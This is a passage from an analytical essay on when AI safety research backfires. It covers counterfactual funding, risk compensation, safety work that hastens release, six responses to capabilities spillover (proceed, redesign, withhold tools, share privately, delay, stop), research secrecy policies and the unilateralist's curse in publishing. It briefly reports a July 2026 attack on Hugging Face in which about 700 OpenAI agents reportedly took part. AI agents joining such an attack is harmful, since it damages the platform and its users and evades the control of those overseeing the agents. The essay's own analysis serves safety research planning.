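Another argument from September 2026 applies the counterfactual baseline to the safety benefit. AI companies gain commercially from some safety work because it protects their brand and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation. In a simple model, a company spends on safety until another dollar of safety spending earns as much as another dollar spent on capabilities. If an outside funder pays for work the company would have paid for anyway, such as training models not to take harmful actions, total safety work hardly changes. The company saves money and will probably spend most of it on capabilities.

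The argument's author acknowledges that people who care about existential risk may do the work better than people chasing visible safety scores, and that the model applies much less to work with little commercial value, such as research that matters only for far more powerful systems.

If a company would have done the work anyway, funding it also does less harm, because the company would have produced the spillover at about the same time. A funder should then worry more about wasting money than about speeding up AI. Public work is an exception, because it also reaches companies that would not have paid for it.

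A second part of the argument is that visible failures warn companies, governments and the public about risk, which leads to more safety effort, then fewer visible failures and less concern. Safety effort would then behave like the heating in a room with a thermostat, which works harder when someone opens a window, so the temperature hardly changes. The main example of a failure that raised concern sharply is the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part.

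On this view, research that prevents small failures can do harm by removing the pressure for regulation. The argument's author would prefer that companies start using techniques for controlling untrustworthy AI only once AI systems would otherwise be able to take over the world.

This argument is too risky to use as a rule. A company would have to recognise when its models had become that dangerous, and its safeguards would have to work the first time. The author is unsure how long it takes to install those safeguards. Early failures also harm people. The argument is more useful for comparing projects, because it favours work that companies have little reason to fund and that does more than make problems less visible.

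### Safety work that hastens deployment

Safety research can lead a company to release a model sooner without making the model more intelligent. For example, a robot that cleaned houses well but occasionally killed a baby would not sell. Research that fixed the visible failures would make the robot profitable, and the company might then build and release a more powerful version with failures that nobody had seen.

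How much harm false reassurance does depends on how failures develop. If failures gradually worsen as systems improve, each bit of safety research reduces some harm. False reassurance is most dangerous if safety is very hard, decision-makers don't realise it, and failures stay hidden until a system is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. A modest amount of research could then reassure a company without preventing the catastrophe.

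*notes on risk compensation* analyses the related problem of people taking more risk because they feel protected, and concludes that the extra risk can cancel some or all of a safety gain, or even outweigh it. In an invented example of safety work backfiring, a company releases a model only if it believes the chance of disaster is below 1 per cent. It estimates 3 per cent for its new model, when the true figure is 4, and holds the model back. Safety work then cuts the true chance to 2 per cent and the company's estimate to 0.5 per cent. The company releases the model, and the chance of disaster from it rises from zero to 2 per cent. This happens because the work halved the true chance but cut the estimate to a sixth of what it was. If it had halved both, the estimate would have been 1.5 per cent and the company would still have held the model back.

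Even with accurate estimates, a company that bears only part of the loss from a disaster may accept a higher risk than society would.

Hendrycks and Mazeika replied in 2022 that many companies lacked any credible safety effort, though the field should guard against a false sense of security in future. That reply is dated, because the leading companies now publish safety policies and use test results to justify releases.

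Some critics conclude that safety researchers shouldn't work at AI companies at all. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* takes this position, but the careers organisation whose job board it criticised replied that such jobs can be the best step for some people. A reviewer of one research line doesn't have to settle that dispute, but should ask which release decision, if any, depends on the result. If a company would release the model regardless, better safety is simply an improvement. If the result is the last condition for release, the reviewer should check whether the tests measure the danger or only the failures that the researchers set out to fix.

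### Six responses

A team can do more than publish everything or abandon the project.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Spillover is negligible, or small beside a well-supported safety gain | Detecting trojans in neural networks |
| Redesign towards the narrow part | The safety gain comes from a part that can stand alone | Working on calibration instead of truthfulness as a whole |
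| Publish findings without tools | Most of the spillover would come from code, data or a trained model | Agents that can search for ways to raise any score |
| Share privately | A few known people can deliver most of the safety benefit | A way to draw hidden abilities out of a model, for those testing it for danger |
| Delay | Others will probably publish soon, or a safeguard is nearly ready | A training method that several groups are developing |
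| Stop | The spillover is large, no redesign removes it and the safety gain is small | Training forecasters on outcomes, if it proved to raise general ability however researchers did it |

The six can be combined, and a team may need different answers for different parts of one project. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) separates decisions about content, timing and distribution, and notes that researchers already choose which results to promote and to whom. Publishing quietly is therefore a mild restriction that fits existing practice. Christiano said that Anthropic had trained a conversational agent much like ChatGPT long before ChatGPT's release and used it for research with almost no publicity, although it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money.

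Redesign is the best response when it works, because it keeps the safety benefit and needs no secrecy. But some projects can't be narrowed. One proposal is to speed up only the abilities that would make AI a better alignment researcher, such as reasoning about philosophy or about questions whose answers nobody can check. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* objects that the obstacles to alignment research are also obstacles to capabilities research, so a model that overcame them would be better at both. Teams that choose this kind of redesign should run the same transfer experiments as anyone else.

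Publishing findings without tools is fairly easy to defend to other scientists. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine learning researchers, who thought that authors should almost always share their results and a detailed description of their methods. Fewer thought that authors must share the code, the training data or the trained model.

Withholding tools works better against misuse than against capabilities spillover. It can stop a criminal who lacks the skill to rebuild them, but the companies that contribute most to AI progress could rewrite a modest piece of software in days. Withholding helps more when the missing part is hard to reproduce, such as a large dataset or a model that took months to train. It does nothing when the finding itself is the useful part, as it was for the designers of H3.

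Private sharing has a similar weakness. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the possibility of sharing some results only with people and organisations that meet set criteria, such as good information security and respect for ethical norms. But the people best placed to use a safety method often work at large AI companies, which are also best placed to use it to advance capabilities. Sharing with independent testers and government institutes avoids this conflict if they can apply the method themselves. If the method is useful only inside a company, the team could ask for a written limit on its use, though the limit would be hard to enforce.

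Delay and private sharing work well together. Suppose that, without the project, the method in the invented example would appear 6 months later, and that the team delays its public release by 3 months. The method then reaches other developers 3 months early instead of 6, so the added risk falls from 0.012 to 0.006 points. The project is once again worth doing, provided that the people who need the method for safety get it immediately. Without private sharing, the delay would also reduce the benefit.

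Research is hardest to stop once people's jobs depend on it. One defence of uncertain safety research is that a programme is easier to stop than to start, so researchers should continue while they learn more. One reader replied that stopping is often harder, especially when the only people who can judge the work are the specialists paid to do it. This strengthens the case for setting the stopping condition in advance.

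### Secrecy policies and their costs

Two safety organisations have made it their general policy to withhold research results. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, announced that it would keep most new results internal by default. Staff would publish a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI worried that its work might bring advanced AI closer. It also wanted its researchers to think freely, without first asking whether each idea would be safe to publish.

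At the end of 2020 MIRI's leaders announced that the research they had pursued under the policy had largely failed to meet their hopes. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with that, but outsiders had little to examine in the meantime, so they couldn't point out errors or tell donors whether the work was going well.

Conjecture's 2022 policy sorts projects by who may know about them. Only named people may know about a secret project, a private one stays within the company and a trusted circle, and anybody may know about a public one. Sorting projects takes more effort than applying one default to all of them, but it lets harmless work benefit from outside criticism and makes somebody state who should know about each idea.

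Withholding research also harms the wider field. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) points out that openness currently gives outsiders some view of which projects AI laboratories are running, which they need to hold the laboratories accountable. Withholding can also lead teams to repeat each other's mistakes. If Google DeepMind had kept its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders private, other teams would have learned the same lesson more slowly. Negative results about a safety method rarely help anyone build more capable AI, so even a secretive organisation can usually publish them.

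### When several teams hold the same result

The unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named and analysed, also applies to publishing. Suppose that publishing a method would do net harm of 1 unit, and that each team's estimate of its value contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. One team acting alone will wrongly think that publishing is beneficial 16 per cent of the time. If five teams have the method and each decides separately, the chance that at least one publishes is

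1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58

With ten teams it is about 82 per cent, even if all of them are careful and well-meaning.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend giving weight to what the group as a whole would choose. If the five teams voted and followed the majority, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall to about 3 per cent, assuming their errors are independent. But teams that read the same forums and know the same people will tend to make the same mistake, which makes a vote among them less informative.

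A veto creates the reverse problem. If publishing would bring a net *benefit* of 1 unit and any of the five teams could block it, the team with the most pessimistic estimate would decide, and the method would stay unpublished 58 per cent of the time. A review panel in which any member can stop a paper has the same bias, so majority voting is usually a better rule.

A team that is unsure whether to publish a result can ask two or three others who are likely to have found it too why they haven't published. Their silence alone is weak evidence that they think publishing would be harmful, since they may not have found the method or may be keeping it for commercial reasons. If the answers leave the decision close, waiting is usually better, because a team can publish a withheld method later but can't withdraw a published one. The exception is a safety method that people need soon, for example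 to test a model that a company is about to release.
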